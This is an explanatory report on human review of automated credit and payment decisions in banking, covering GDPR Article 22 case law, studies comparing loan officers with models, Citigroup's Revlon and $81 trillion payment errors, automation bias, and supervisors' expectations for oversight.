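Suppose a nurse applies online for a €10,000 loan (all the numbers in this example are invented). The bank's software combines her answers with her account history and a report from a credit agency. It rejects some applicants under fixed rules, for instance if they are under 18. For everyone else, a model estimates the chance of default. A common type adds or subtracts an amount for each fact about the applicant and converts the total, z, into a probability:

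p = 1/(1 + e^(−z))

Every applicant starts at −3.0. Two late payments on the nurse's credit report add 0.8, and a job she has held for less than a year adds 0.5. Her savings subtract 0.1, bringing her total to −1.8, which gives a default probability of 14.2%. Credit agencies often present such a probability as a score, with a higher number for a safer borrower.

The bank then compares her probability of default with a cut-off. If it earns €800 on a loan that the borrower repays and loses €6,000 on one that defaults, it breaks even at the default probability p where (1 − p) × 800 = p × 6,000, which is about 11.8%. The nurse's probability is higher than that, so the software refuses her.

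A loan officer can enter this process at several points. The bank may send her all applications close to the cut-off, a form of escalation. She may find a mistake in the data and have the software recalculate the score. She can also override the result by reversing the software's approval or refusal, or by changing the amount or the interest rate. At some lenders she sees a case only if the applicant complains.

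Overrides can also help a bank find out whether its cut-off is too strict. A bank normally learns only how its approved borrowers behave, so it can't judge the cut-off if nobody ever approves an applicant below it.

### What Article 22 prohibits

Article 22 of the EU's General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR) gives people the right not to be subject to a decision "based solely on automated processing" if it has legal or similarly significant effects on them. The regulation's preamble gives the automatic refusal of an online credit application as an example. The article applies alongside the duty of human oversight in the EU's AI Act.

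A firm may still let software decide alone in any of these cases:

- The decision is necessary for entering into or performing a contract with the person.
- EU or national law authorises it and provides suitable safeguards.
- The person has explicitly consented.

If the firm relies on a contract or consent, it must at least let the person obtain human intervention, express their point of view and contest the decision. A national law that authorises automated decisions must provide the same safeguards.

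Unless an exception applies, Article 22 therefore requires human-in-the-loop oversight, meaning that someone must take a real part in the decision before it takes effect. Under an exception, the software can refuse the nurse within seconds, and an employee has to look at her case only if she asks. That is closer to what the FSB calls contestability.

### The SCHUFA judgment

SCHUFA, a private German credit agency, gives lenders scores that estimate how likely people are to repay. A lender refused a woman a loan after receiving unfavourable information from SCHUFA. She asked the agency to show her the data it held about her and to delete entries she thought were wrong. SCHUFA told her her score and described its method in broad terms. It would not reveal which facts it had counted or how it weighted them, citing trade secrecy. It also said that its clients made the decisions about contracts.

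Hesse's data protection authority rejected her complaint, and she appealed to the administrative court in Wiesbaden. That court asked the Court of Justice of the European Union (CJEU) whether calculating the score was itself an automated decision under Article 22 if the lender "draws strongly" on it. The CJEU answered yes in *OQ v Land Hessen* on 7 December 2023.

Article 22 applies only if there is a decision, it rests solely on automated processing, and it affects the person significantly. Nobody disputed that SCHUFA produced its scores automatically. The Wiesbaden court had found that a low score led banks to refuse a loan "in almost all cases", so the effect was significant. SCHUFA itself had not refused anyone a loan, so the hard question was whether a score is a decision at all, as Verfassungsblog (2023), a German-based blog on constitutional law, pointed out.

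The CJEU interpreted "decision" broadly, partly to close a loophole. If only the bank's refusal counted as an automated decision, SCHUFA would not have to explain its score, and the bank would be unable to, because it generally doesn't know how SCHUFA calculated it. Applicants would then be unable to get the explanation they were entitled to.

Calculating such a score is therefore prohibited unless one of the exceptions applies. The CJEU described Article 22 as a prohibition in principle, so a firm can break it even if no applicant objects. The Wiesbaden court seriously doubted that German law provided a valid exception, because the relevant statute regulates how lenders use scores but not how agencies produce them.

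### The employee who only confirms the score

Before the judgment, a credit agency could deny making an automated decision by saying that the bank decided, and the bank could deny it by saying that its employee did. The judgment removed the agency's defence. It also weakened the bank's, at least according to Law360's *Major EU AI Banking Ruling Will Reverberate Across Sectors*, which notes that people at the banks may have been involved but followed the scores in almost all cases.

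Suppose 1,000 applicants at a bank have low scores. If loan officers refuse 995 of them, the score has in practice determined the outcome, and Article 22 still applies even though the officers signed the decisions. If they approve 300, the bank is evidently giving weight to other factors. The CJEU did not set a percentage at which a lender begins to draw "strongly" on a score.

This test concerns how much the score influences the decision, not how hard the officer works. An officer who studies every file for an hour and sincerely agrees with the score 995 times has the same override rate as one who clicks "refuse" without reading, perhaps through automation bias. A bank that wants to show that its officers make the decisions therefore needs other evidence, such as the reasons they recorded or the extra documents they requested.

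The judgment also means that an applicant may have to persuade both the credit agency and the bank. The right to human intervention applies to the firm responsible for the automated decision, which in this case was the credit agency. An employee there can delete a debt that belongs to someone else and have the score recalculated, but only the bank can grant the loan.

### An explanation the applicant can use

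A right to contest a refusal is little use to someone who doesn't know the reason for it. The CJEU addressed this problem on 27 February 2025 in a case about Dun & Bradstreet Austria, another credit agency. A mobile phone company had refused a customer a €10-a-month contract because of the agency's automated assessment. Her credit score was good, according to *Credit reference agencies, consumer profiling and the GDPR* (2025), a post on a legal blog.

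The court held that she was entitled to an explanation that would let her understand and challenge the decision, according to the CJEU's press release *Automated credit assessment* (2025). CDBF's *The credit scoring company must not disclose its algorithm* notes that the agency does not have to publish its algorithm but must explain the procedure and principles it actually applied to her. In the nurse's case, a bank could meet the purpose of this rule by telling her that two late payments had raised her estimated risk from 6.9% to 14.2%. She could then check whether the payments were hers. This explanation would help her more than a copy of the formula or a general statement that the bank considers "payment history".

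The judgment also limits the trade-secret defence that SCHUFA had used against its own applicant. A firm that considers part of the explanation a trade secret must give that part to a court or data protection authority, which weighs the firm's interests against the applicant's. *How much information needs to be provided to data subjects* (2025), a briefing by the law firm Arthur Cox, treats this as a practical matter for any organisation that uses automated decisions, not just credit agencies.

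### Plans to loosen the rule

In November 2025 the European Commission proposed changing Article 22 as part of the Digital Omnibus, a package meant to simplify EU digital law. EDRi (2026), a network of digital rights groups, objected that the proposal would turn a ban with limited exceptions into a permission with conditions. The proposal would also let firms treat an automated decision as necessary for a contract even if a person could have made the same decision.

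National governments resisted the first change but largely accepted the second. The Council of the EU's *Omnibus VII (Digital Omnibus)* (2026), a note on a compromise draft from April, explains that the draft kept the prohibition and all three exceptions, and put the looser meaning of "necessary" in a recital, a passage in the preamble that guides interpretation. That draft was not final, since the Council's presidency presented five drafts between January and June, according to the Council of the EU's *Mandate for negotiations with the European Parliament* (2026).

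EU governments agreed their position on the Digital Omnibus on 21 October (Council of the EU, *Digital rulebook*, 2026). White reported the next day in *EU member states finalize negotiating stance on Digital Omnibus* that talks could begin only once the European Parliament had settled its own position. Until the governments and Parliament agree on a new text, Article 22 applies as it stands.

If the final law follows the April draft, a bank could argue that instant automated decisions are necessary for its online loans even though it employs loan officers who could make them. It would still have to provide a human reviewer on request. Fewer people would be involved before a refusal, so it would matter more whether applicants know they can ask for a reviewer afterwards.

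### Car loans with and without underwriters

Loan officers do not reliably make better decisions than software, which complicates the case for human review. When a large US car lender introduced automated underwriting in 2013, it compared the two by assigning each application at random, with equal probability, to the new system or to its human underwriters for a time. Neither therefore received easier applicants on average. *Rise of the Machines* (Jansen, Nguyen and Shams, 2021) analyses the results, which cover about 2 million applications from 4,000 dealerships and some 140,000 resulting loans.

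The software's loans earned the lender a profit of about 29.1%, compared with 26.4% for the underwriters' loans, a relative improvement of 10.2%. Its borrowers were also 1.6 percentage points less likely to default, a relative reduction of 6.8%. But its loans carried interest rates 0.44 percentage points higher, so part of the extra profit came from charging borrowers more, and an applicant might reasonably have preferred the underwriter.

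Jansen and colleagues found signs that the underwriters' incentives were part of the problem. The lender required an exception and a higher interest rate when a risky borrower's loan exceeded 125% of the car's value. It also had to outbid other lenders for each loan. An underwriter who wanted to win the loan could therefore keep it just under 125% and offer a risky borrower a competitive rate. Among loans just below 125%, those handled by the software had a default rate 8 percentage points (38%) lower after three years than those handled by underwriters.

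The published version of *Rise of the Machines* adds that human underwriters and software did about equally well on simple, low-risk loans. The underwriters' results got much worse as loans became riskier and more complex, while the software's stayed fairly stable.

These results are strong evidence about replacing people but weaker evidence about human review, because the underwriters worked in place of the software and did not check its output. The results are also old, since the system dates from 2013, though newer models have probably made prediction harder for people to match.

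### A slider for trade creditors

An experiment from late 2018 tested something closer to an override. Costello, Down and Mehta studied suppliers that offer trade credit, which lets business customers pay after delivery and in effect makes the supplier a lender (*Machine plus man*, *Journal of Accounting and Economics*, 2020; 2019 version titled *Machine + Man*). The suppliers subscribed to Credit2B, a platform whose neural network scored each customer from 0 to 100 and recommended a credit limit.

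The researchers and the platform added a slider that let a supplier raise or lower the recommended limit using its own expertise and private information. They gave it to a randomly chosen half of 428 suppliers, which together had nearly 500,000 customers. The suppliers did not know they were in an experiment. Those with the slider set limits further from the recommendations but did not lend more in total. They shifted credit from some customers to others, mostly by making many small cuts and fewer large increases.

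Late payment fell 13% more among the suppliers with the slider than among the others. Costello and colleagues call this a reduction in defaults, by which they mean customers slipping from on time to up to 30 days late. The probability that a debt went to a collection agency also fell more among the suppliers with the slider.

All of the improvement came from customers that were private companies with no social media accounts. For customers listed on a stock exchange or active on social media, the suppliers' judgement added nothing measurable to the model. Among customers that several suppliers were competing for, the suppliers' judgement made late payment worse. However, orders rose much more at suppliers with the slider. The model had been trained only to predict late payment, while some credit managers may have knowingly accepted slow payers to win sales.

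The experiment has important limits. It tracked results for only two months after the first month with the slider. The platform didn't record how people moved the slider, so the researchers inferred its use from the amounts lent. Many suppliers in the comparison group had already been departing from the recommended limits, so the study shows the effect of more discretion compared with less, rather than the effect of human judgment compared with full automation.

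### A lender that brought its loan officers back

*The Value of Man in AI + Man* (Chen, Cheng and colleagues, 2025) describes a lender in Zhejiang, China, that relied on loan officers for its loan decisions from 2016 to 2020 and on AI alone from 2021 to mid-2023. The lender then hired new officers to make the final decisions, with the AI advising them.

The lender introduced human review because its AI was rejecting so many applicants that the business struggled to grow, not because it was approving bad loans. Chinese regulators had capped interest rates, so the AI could no longer offset a high risk with a high rate. The regulators evidently did not order human review themselves. The officers' job was partly to find good borrowers among those the AI would refuse.

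The AI now examines more than 20,000 variables about a small business owner and recommends whether to lend, how much, at what rate and for how long. A loan officer reads its report, meets online for about 30 minutes with the applicant and the employee who handled the application, then makes the decision. Chen and colleagues compared the AI's recommendations with the officers' decisions for about 18,500 loans that officers approved in 2024.

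| Average per loan | AI's recommendation | Officer's decision |
|---|---|---|
| Credit limit | 126,947 yuan | 161,846 yuan |
| Interest rate | 18.15% | 14.51% |
| Term | 16.6 months | 24.6 months |
| Profit | 13,377 yuan (estimated) | 13,153 yuan |

The AI had recommended refusal for 61% of these loans. The officers clearly did more than confirm the AI's score, and under a test like the one in the SCHUFA judgment it would be hard to argue that the lender drew strongly on the score. But their independence made little difference to profit. They improved on the AI's estimated profit in 52% of cases, and the median difference was close to zero. On average they did slightly worse, by 0.5% of the amount lent, because a few decisions went very badly. In the worst 1% of cases, the officer's changes cost more than 27% of the loan, while in the best 1% they gained more than 11%.

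The officers' notes and working hours help explain which decisions went well. The table converts the researchers' estimates into percentage points of the amount lent.

| Circumstance | Associated change in the officer's contribution |
|---|---|
| Officer used information the AI lacked, such as a family's willingness to help repay | 0.2 to 0.9 points better |
| Personal connections, or pressure to meet approval targets | 0.6 to 1.1 points worse |
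| Complicated application, or an unfamiliar industry | 0.7 to 1.4 points worse |
| Busiest hours, or the half hour before dinner | 0.2 to 0.4 points worse |

In July 2024 the lender began to count defaults explicitly when it evaluated officers. After that, most of the incentive problems did less damage, and the officers made better use of what they learned in meetings. But complexity and fatigue did more damage, perhaps because the officers now had more to think about.

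The profit comparison is weaker than the other results because nobody knows how the AI's version of each loan would have turned out. The researchers assumed that borrowers would have drawn and repaid the same proportion of a smaller, more expensive loan. For loans that the AI would have refused, their main calculation still credited it with a profit, based on the terms it would otherwise have offered. They got similar results on when human review helps or hurts when they used the lender's average interest rate for those loans instead. The sample also leaves out every application that an officer refused, so the study would not show it if officers did their best work by stopping bad loans that the AI would have approved.

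How a lender tells its officers to use the AI may also matter. In a field experiment, *The Power of Disagreement*, loan officers made more accurate and fairer decisions when encouraged to question the AI's recommendations instead of automatically accepting them, Tian Lu of Arizona State University told ASU News (*Keeping tabs on the algorithm*, 2026). This supports active review, but it doesn't show that more disagreement is always better. The officers in Zhejiang disagreed most of the time and gained almost nothing on average.

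### When an override pays

The studies conflict less than their headlines suggest, because they compared different things. The car lender replaced people with software, the suppliers got more freedom to adjust a model, and the Chinese officers made the final decision after reading an AI's report. In each case, the result depended largely on whether the person had useful information that the model lacked and a reason to use it well.

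For example, suppose the software at the invented bank from the beginning of this section rejects a group of applicants with an average default probability of 14%, and a loan officer may approve some of them. Each good loan still earns €800 and each default still costs €6,000.

| How the officer chooses | Default rate of those she approves | Expected result per loan |
|---|---|---|
| She knows who has reliable support or steady customers | 10% | €120 profit |
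| She guesses | 14% | €152 loss |
| She helps friends or tries to meet a target | 18% | €424 loss |

A human reviewer has to do noticeably better than guessing for approvals that override the software to make money, because the software turned those applicants down for a reason.

Suppliers often have the knowledge to do that because they deal with a customer repeatedly, hear about its plans and see its orders. Their advantage disappeared when customers were active on social media, perhaps because the model could learn about those customers from public sources. An underwriter who receives a car buyer's application through a dealer probably knows little beyond what is in the file, and the software can use more of that file. Chen and colleagues cite Liu (2022), who found that loan officers at a small-business lender used fewer pieces of recorded information than a machine-learning model did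 and gave too much weight to striking ones.

People therefore seem to do well on some difficult loans and badly on others. They helped most with trade customers that the model knew little about, but did worst with complex car loans. Someone who has dealt with a customer for years may find it easy to judge despite a thin file. A complicated file is hard for a person to interpret, and without extra knowledge she has nothing to offset that difficulty. The Chinese officers did better when they had extra information and worse when the application was complicated.

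Incentives can cancel out good information. The car underwriters wanted to win auctions, some suppliers wanted orders, and some Chinese officers had approved fewer loans than their colleagues. A bank that adds human review but pays its reviewers by volume is likely to get more approvals, whatever the reviewers know. Personal bias can also cancel out good information, and it may harm applicants who never become borrowers and so don't appear in profit or default figures.

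A lender would make better use of its officers' time by having them review applications with missing information rather than those with low scores. For example, it could send them an application from a small firm with few public records and leave a standard loan with a complete file to the software.

### A reason that does not depend on accuracy

Human review can also serve the applicant, by letting her put her case to someone with the power to change the outcome. This reason holds even if the bank proves that its model makes better decisions on average than its loan officers. Suppose the nurse's two late payments belong to another woman with the same name. Without them, her total is −2.6 and her default probability is 6.9%, well below the cut-off, so refusing her was a mistake, however accurate the model is for other applicants.

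To put this right, the reviewer needs to listen, check the record, remove the mistake and have the software recalculate the score. She doesn't have to predict defaults better than the model. The bank also benefits, because at 6.9% it can expect to earn about €330 on a loan it would otherwise have refused.

Reviews on request may also be more accurate than the lending studies suggest, because an applicant who objects often brings information the model did not have, such as proof of identity or a letter confirming a permanent job. The reviewer's position is then more like the supplier's than the car underwriter's. This is plausible but unproven, since none of these studies tested reviews that applicants had requested.

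Asking for human review after a refusal is unlikely to leave an applicant worse off, except for the time it takes, because she has already been refused and can choose whether to ask. Human reviewers can be tired or prejudiced, and might treat applicants worse than software would. That is a serious argument against having a person decide every application, but a weaker one against a right to review after a refusal.

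A bigger weakness is that confident applicants will probably challenge refusals more often than people who assume the bank must be right or do not know they can object. A persuasive applicant may also win over a reviewer without being a better risk. If lenders move human reviewers from before the decision to after it, as the planned change to Article 22 could allow, they should tell every refused applicant how to ask for a review and which facts counted against the application.

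The bank can use different people and standards for the two purposes. It might reasonably let software approve or refuse most standard loans, because its officers don't make those decisions more accurate. It would keep a smaller team for disputed refusals, with enough time to examine the evidence and the authority to reverse the result. Fidelity expected some reviewers to spend 12 seconds on each application, which would not have been enough time to read the nurse's letter.

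A better test of this team than its reversal rate is how often the reviewer corrected the data and reconsidered the loan when an applicant showed that the data were wrong. Many refusals are correct, so the reversal rate could be low even if the team was doing its job.

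## Citigroup's mistaken payments and the limits of human checking

A reviewer with enough time and authority can still approve a bad transaction. Staff at Citigroup did so in 2020, when the bank mistakenly sent about $900 million to a company's lenders, and in 2024, when it credited a customer with $81 trillion. Neither mistake involved AI, but both transactions went through maker-checker, the control BNY now applies to its AI agents, so they help show how far a bank can rely on that control.

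### Three approvals for the Revlon payment

Citibank, Citigroup's main banking unit, administered a $1.8 billion loan to the cosmetics company Revlon. On 11 August 2020 it meant to send the lenders $7.8 million in interest, but it also sent them the whole outstanding principal, about $894 million, three years before the loan was due. The Second Circuit, a federal appeals court, explains how this happened in *Citibank v. Brigade* (2022).

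Some lenders were exchanging their part of the loan for a new one that day. The easiest way to handle this in Flexcube, the bank's loan software, was to enter the transaction as if Revlon were repaying everything. Staff would then direct the principal to a "wash account", which keeps the money inside the bank. Flexcube sent money out by default, so the person entering the payment had to put the wash account in three fields, labelled "principal", "front" and "fund", but he set only the principal field.

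Citibank required three people to approve such a payment, a procedure it called "six-eye" approval. A contractor in India entered the payment, his team manager checked it, and a senior Citibank manager in Delaware gave final approval. All three believed that setting the principal field was enough, so the entry looked correct to both reviewers.

Extra reviewers add little if they all make the same mistake. Suppose two reviewers each miss one error in ten. If their misses are unrelated, only one error in 100 gets past both. But if both have learned the same wrong rule, they will miss every error that rule allows, and so will a third reviewer with the same training. Gun's language models agreed on wrong answers about loan covenants for much the same reason.

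Citibank discovered the mistake the next day and asked for the principal back. Lenders who had received about $385 million agreed to return it, according to the law firm Choate (2022), but others refused to return more than $500 million. Revlon's loans were then trading at 20% to 30% of their face value, so these lenders had little hope of recovering as much otherwise. In February 2021, a district court let them keep the money under a New York rule that can protect a lender who receives a mistaken repayment of a genuine debt. The appeals court overturned that decision on 8 September 2022. It held that the rule did not apply, because the lenders' managers had notice of the mistake and the loan was not yet due.

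### $81 trillion in place of $280

In March 2024 Citigroup's sanctions screening stopped four payments, totalling $280, to a customer's escrow account in Brazil. The bank soon cleared them, but they stayed stuck in its system. The technology team told a payments employee to enter them by hand on a backup screen that staff rarely used. The amount field on that screen already contained 15 zeros, which the employee was supposed to delete. The employee did not, and in April the bank credited the customer with $81 trillion.

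The payments employee missed the error, and so did a second person assigned to check the entry before the bank processed it the next morning. A third employee noticed a problem with the bank's account balances and caught the error 90 minutes after it posted. The bank reversed it several hours later, according to The Irish Times' *Citigroup erroneously credited client account with $81 trillion instead of $280* (2025), which reprints a Financial Times report.

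No money left the bank. Citigroup said that nobody could have executed a payment of that size (Lake, 2025, *Citigroup's $81 trillion mistake is a warning*). The claim is credible because the sum was more than 500 times the bank's market value.

The employee who caught the error was looking at the bank's balances, where $81 trillion is hard to overlook, while the checker was looking at a form on an unfamiliar screen. An automatic limit on the amount would have caught the error sooner. Citigroup's London desk lacked a similar hard block during the 2022 basket trade.

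Citigroup had ten near misses of at least $1 billion in 2024 and 13 the year before. A near miss is a case in which a bank processes the wrong amount but recovers the money. In another Citigroup near miss, an employee pasted an account number into the amount field and created a payment of about $6 billion, which the bank found on the next business day, according to The Washington Times (2025). A failure rate for maker-checker can't be calculated from these figures, because nobody outside the bank knows how many errors its checkers caught.

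Citigroup's public response was to rely less on people. Its chief executive, Jane Fraser, called the Revlon payment a "massive unforced error" and gave examples of manual processes that the bank needed to automate, according to American Banker's *Citigroup wins appeal in $500 million Revlon transfer case*. The bank responded in much the same way to the $81 trillion error. Automation is a sensible fix for a field full of zeros, but it also produces its own errors, which banks often assign people to find.

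### Why reviewers stop looking

*Trusting the Tool* (2026) summarizes earlier research on two kinds of error caused by automation bias. People follow wrong advice (an error of commission), or they miss a problem that the machine did not flag (an error of omission). A bank reviewer makes an error of commission if she releases a payment to the wrong country because an AI agent filled in the wrong code. She makes an error of omission if she overlooks a duplicate payment because the agent raised no alert. The Revlon reviewers do not quite fit either description, since no machine had recommended anything to them.

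In 2010 the psychologists Parasuraman and Manzey reviewed research on automated aids in aviation, medicine and the military. According to *When Helpfulness Overrides Causal Caution* (2026), they attributed over-reliance to limited attention. People focus where they think they need to, so they are especially likely to skip their own checks when they have a lot to think about. The overloaded stock analysts who forecast less accurately after FactSet added AI may be an example.

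This is worse when errors are rare. A reviewer who spends two minutes on each item gets through about 210 in a seven-hour day. If 10% of the items are wrong, she can find 21 errors a day. At 1% she can find about two a day, and at 0.1% only about one a week. Careful reading then almost never finds anything, but her manager can still see the delays it causes.

*Faster AI, Uneven Frontier* (2026) cites two experiments that fit this explanation. In 2022 Dell'Acqua found that recruiters with a high-quality AI read CVs less carefully, and performed worse, than recruiters with a deliberately imperfect one. In 2023 Dratsch and colleagues gave radiologists reading mammograms wrong suggestions that were presented as an AI's. The radiologists' accuracy fell from roughly 80% to between 20% and 45%, and experience reduced the effect but did not eliminate it.

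Reviewers can also keep trusting a model after it has become less accurate. The publisher Wolters Kluwer warns in a survey report on AI risk in US banking that changes in customers, markets and criminals' methods can "silently degrade" a model without setting off any internal alert. A reviewer used to an error rate of 1% may keep reading at the same speed after the rate has risen to 5%.

*Survey for Categorising Explainable AI Studies Using Data Analysis Task Frameworks* (2025) counted nine studies that found automation bias and four that did not. Five of the nine used online workers, who earn more by finishing quickly and had no stake in tasks such as guessing whether a criminal would reoffend. The evidence of bias was much weaker or absent when specialists did work that resembled their own jobs. This is encouraging for banks, as long as their reviewers benefit from being right, not only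 from being fast.

*Another potential AI problem* (Crosman, 2026) reported in June that bank leaders and industry observers feared "automation complacency", in which bored staff miss the mistakes of models that are usually right. Their concerns included reviewers who defer to the AI and incentives that reward speed. In October, *Beware the AI sycophant and 'cognitive surrender'* (Campbell, 2026) reported a related warning from bank leaders and academics that AI can reinforce bad decisions and make people think more alike. If reviewers come to think more alike, they will also miss the same errors.

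### People and AI against the better of the two

The best-known evidence on combining people with AI is now somewhat old. *When Are Combinations of Humans and AI Useful?* (Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone, 2024) pooled 370 results from 106 experiments published between January 2020 and June 2023. It used Hedges' g, the difference between two average results divided by the typical spread of the results. People with AI did better than people alone (g = 0.64), but worse than the better of the two alone (g = −0.23).

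The outcome depended heavily on whether people or the AI performed better alone. When people did, the combination beat both (g = 0.46), but when the AI did, adding people made the results worse than the AI's own (g = −0.54). The table shows the share of correct answers on two tasks from one of the experiments.

| Task | AI alone | People alone | People with AI |
|---|---|---|---|
| Spotting fake hotel reviews | 73% | 55% | 69% |
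| Classifying pictures of birds | 73% | 81% | 90% |

Vaccaro and colleagues suggest that people who know a task well can tell when the AI is wrong. People who were not much better than chance at spotting fake reviews had little basis for correcting an AI that was right 73% of the time.

In October 2026 the same researchers published a larger analysis, limited to generative AI, that found the same pattern (Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone, 2026, in *AutoAnalysis*). It pooled 1,955 results from 420 papers, using AI agents to find the studies and extract the data. People with AI did better than people alone (g = 0.53) but worse than the better of people alone or AI alone (g = −0.35), although only 171 results allowed the second comparison. Results varied widely between studies, and the researchers checked only 30 papers at each stage of the agents' work.

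Neither analysis settles whether a bank should keep its reviewers. Most participants in the earlier experiments made the whole decision after seeing the AI's advice, but a reviewer can have the narrower job of catching some of the AI's errors and leaving its correct answers alone. She can do that well even if she would be worse than the AI at the task itself.

### Catching a language model's errors

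*Why and How People Check Generative AI Output for Mistakes* (Kelley, Feldmann and colleagues, 2026) reports on a representative US survey of 1,503 people, many of whom said they check what AI tells them, for example by comparing it with other online sources. But the survey did not measure whether they found the mistakes.

*EduPanel* (2026) measured how well human reviewers catch errors. Its system uses three language-model agents to score videos of teaching, and the researchers planted wrong scores among the correct ones. Experts clearly disagreed with 44% of the planted errors and 10% of the correct scores. They caught 29% of the errors that were two points off and 55% of those that were four points off. A bank's reviewers would probably do better on something like a country code, which is either right or wrong, but small errors are likely to be harder to catch there too.

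People also catch different errors than machines do. *Auditable Human-Agent Teams for Autonomous X-ray Experimentation* (2026) describes three experiments in which a person worked with several AI agents. The person caught others' errors in 18% of all corrections in two experiments and 8% in the third, compared with 18% to 25% for the lead agent. These percentages exclude errors that nobody caught, so they do not show what share of all errors either one caught. The agents often found problems by reading code and logs, while the person noticed results that made no physical sense.

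### When review adds errors

A reviewer can also change a correct answer to a wrong one. Suppose an AI produces N items and gets a fraction p of them wrong. Reviewers correct a fraction c of the wrong items (the catch rate) and spoil a fraction f of the right ones (the wrongful-change rate). The number of errors after review is

Np(1 − c) + N(1 − p)f.

Suppose an AI processes 10,000 items with an error rate of 1%, making 100 errors. Reviewers who catch 60% of them leave 40. If the reviewers also introduce errors into 0.5% of the 9,900 correct items, they add 49.5, for a total of 89.5. Review has then reduced the total by only about a tenth, even though the reviewers caught most of the AI's errors.

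The table keeps the same reviewers and changes only the accuracy of the AI.

| AI's error rate | Errors before review | Errors missed | Errors added | Errors after review |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | 1,000 | 400 | 45 | 445 |
| 1% | 100 | 40 | 49.5 | 89.5 |
| 0.5% | 50 | 20 | 49.75 | 69.75 |
| 0.1% | 10 | 4 | 49.95 | 53.95 |

Review reduces the number of errors only if reviewers correct more errors than they introduce, which requires pc > (1 − p)f. For these reviewers, the break-even error rate is f/(c + f), or about 0.83%. If the AI's error rate is lower than that, they introduce more errors than they correct.

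The table also overstates how well reviewers would do, because it assumes that they stay equally alert as errors become rarer. At an error rate of 1%, they have to catch at least 49.5% of the errors to offset those they add. If they caught 44%, as the experts in *EduPanel* did, the total number of errors would rise from 100 to 105.5.

But a bank cares about what errors cost as well as how many there are. Suppose a wrong payment costs $10,000 and a wrongful change costs $50, because it only delays a payment until someone sorts it out. At an error rate of 1%, review cuts the expected loss from $1 million to about $402,000 and takes about 333 hours at two minutes an item. Even at 0.1%, where review multiplies the number of errors by more than five, it cuts the loss from $100,000 to about $42,500. Review is harder to justify when a wrongful change is expensive, such as freezing a customer's money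 on the day she is buying a house.

### Testing reviewers and what they change

Few banks can apply this formula without measuring c and f. They can estimate the catch rate by planting errors, as long as the system removes any that get through before money moves. If a reviewer catches 30 of 50 planted errors, her catch rate is probably between 46% and 74%. The planted errors have to resemble real ones, or the bank will measure how well she spots obvious ones. A bank could copy the design of *Think Before You Accept* (2026), an experiment with students that mixed four sound AI writing suggestions with four deliberately flawed ones on similar points. Planting errors may also keep reviewers alert by giving them more to find, but that benefit is less certain than the measurement.

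Override rates are easier to collect but much less informative. In the example above, reviewers change about 110 of the 10,000 items and leave 89.5 errors. A reviewer who changed 110 items at random would have the same override rate and leave about 208 errors. The experts in *EduPanel* revised 17% of ratings when the AI was right and 21% when it was wrong, so the number of revisions was a poor guide to the AI's mistakes. A rate that drops to nearly zero is still worth investigating. To learn more, a bank has to check a sample of the changes to see how many were right.

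### Keeping reviewers alert

The advice Crosman reported includes rotating reviewers, naming a weekly "AI skeptic", showing confidence scores and bringing in outside reviewers. The evidence for rotation is indirect. Rotation should reduce boredom and fatigue, and the Chinese loan officers made worse decisions in their busiest hours. But it would not have prevented the Revlon payment if the next reviewer had learned the same rule about the principal field. Someone from outside the team might have asked why the screen had two other fields.

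Showing reviewers the AI's reasons or sources has had mixed results. The 2024 analysis by Vaccaro and colleagues found that explanations made no significant difference. Their 2026 analysis found that people gained more from AI that gave explanations, though the researchers warn that such comparisons do not prove the explanations caused the gain. *Trusting the Tool* summarises research that suggests a likely reason for the difference. Explanations can increase over-reliance, but they reduce it when checking the output is easy compared with doing the task alone. Highlighting the relevant clause in a contract therefore probably helps, because the reviewer can compare it with the extracted number in seconds. A fluent paragraph about why a borrower is creditworthy may only make the reviewer more confident.

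Better evidence supports making people decide before they see the AI's answer, which *Trusting the Tool* also lists among the methods that reduce over-reliance. This does not eliminate over-reliance. In *Stuck on Suggestions* (2026), medical experts estimated the share of tumour cells in a tissue sample before seeing an AI's estimate. In 560 assessments, they switched to the AI's side of an important threshold 67 times, correcting a mistake in 29 cases and abandoning a right answer in 38. Time pressure did not make the harmful switches more common, but it seemed to make the resulting errors larger.

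Deciding first also takes almost as long as doing the work without AI, so it isn't practical for every item. A bank can ask for a smaller independent judgement instead. Before opening the Revlon entry, the approver could have typed the total he expected to leave the bank, $7.8 million, and the software could have compared it with the roughly $900 million being sent. A checker who retyped $280 from the original instruction would have exposed the $81 trillion error in the same way, and neither person would have needed to understand the screen.

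Reviewing fewer but riskier items appears to leave the fewest errors in this calculation. Suppose the bank can pick out 1,000 of the 10,000 items, and those 1,000 contain 80 of the 100 errors. The same reviewers miss 32 of those errors and introduce 4.6 new ones, and another 20 remain in the unread items. The total is 56.6 errors with a tenth of the work, compared with 89.5 when they read everything.

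Human review depends on choosing the right items to check, and an AI's confidence scores can fail to identify them, as the contract-reading example showed. A bank can also use signs of risk that do not come from the AI. Both of Citigroup's mistakes happened when staff used workarounds, one to rebuild a loan and the other to release stuck payments. A rule that sent every workaround to a reviewer with more time would have picked out both, including the payment that was meant to be only $280.

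## What supervisors ask for and how many banks review AI output

Financial supervisors, the authorities that check how safely banks operate, mostly accept that a bank may send only its riskiest transactions to human reviewers. They expect a bank to oversee its AI and answer for the results, but few of their rules require a person to approve an output before it takes effect.

The FSB's June 2026 consultation report proposes 12 "sound practices", and Sound Practice 10 describes in detail what human oversight could involve. The FSB wants oversight to suit each system's importance, risk, autonomy, complexity and explainability, so a tool that summarises meetings needs less oversight than an agent that pays invoices.

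### Ability, authority and incentive

The FSB considers oversight meaningful when people have "sufficient ability, authority, and incentive to intervene". If any of these is missing, the review may be only a formality.

The three people who approved Citibank's Revlon payment had the authority to stop it, but they lacked the ability to see the mistake because they all misunderstood the screen. A reviewer lacks authority if she can flag a suspicious payment but needs permission to hold it from a manager who is unavailable. Incentives are a problem if her bonus depends on how many payments she clears. If she clears 300 a day and catches two of every ten errors, while a colleague clears 150 and catches eight, a bonus for volume rewards the wrong person. The FSB suggests measuring and rewarding the quality of reviewers' decisions instead, partly to prevent automation bias.

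How well staff can review AI output depends partly on the software. The FSB wants staff to be able to assess what a system produces and to understand its limits. A system can help by showing confidence scores or by prompting staff for feedback in certain situations. Before buying an AI system, a bank should check whether the supplier designed it for this kind of oversight and whether the supplier's own staff oversee updates to the model. An update can change the mistakes a model makes, so reviewers who have learned to look for certain mistakes may miss new ones.

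Suppliers don't always give banks the information they need for such checks. GFMA (2026), a trade association for large banks and other capital-market firms, points out that most of the language models banks use come from a few companies that do not share their training data or test methods. A bank therefore has to learn about a model's weaknesses mainly from its own tests.

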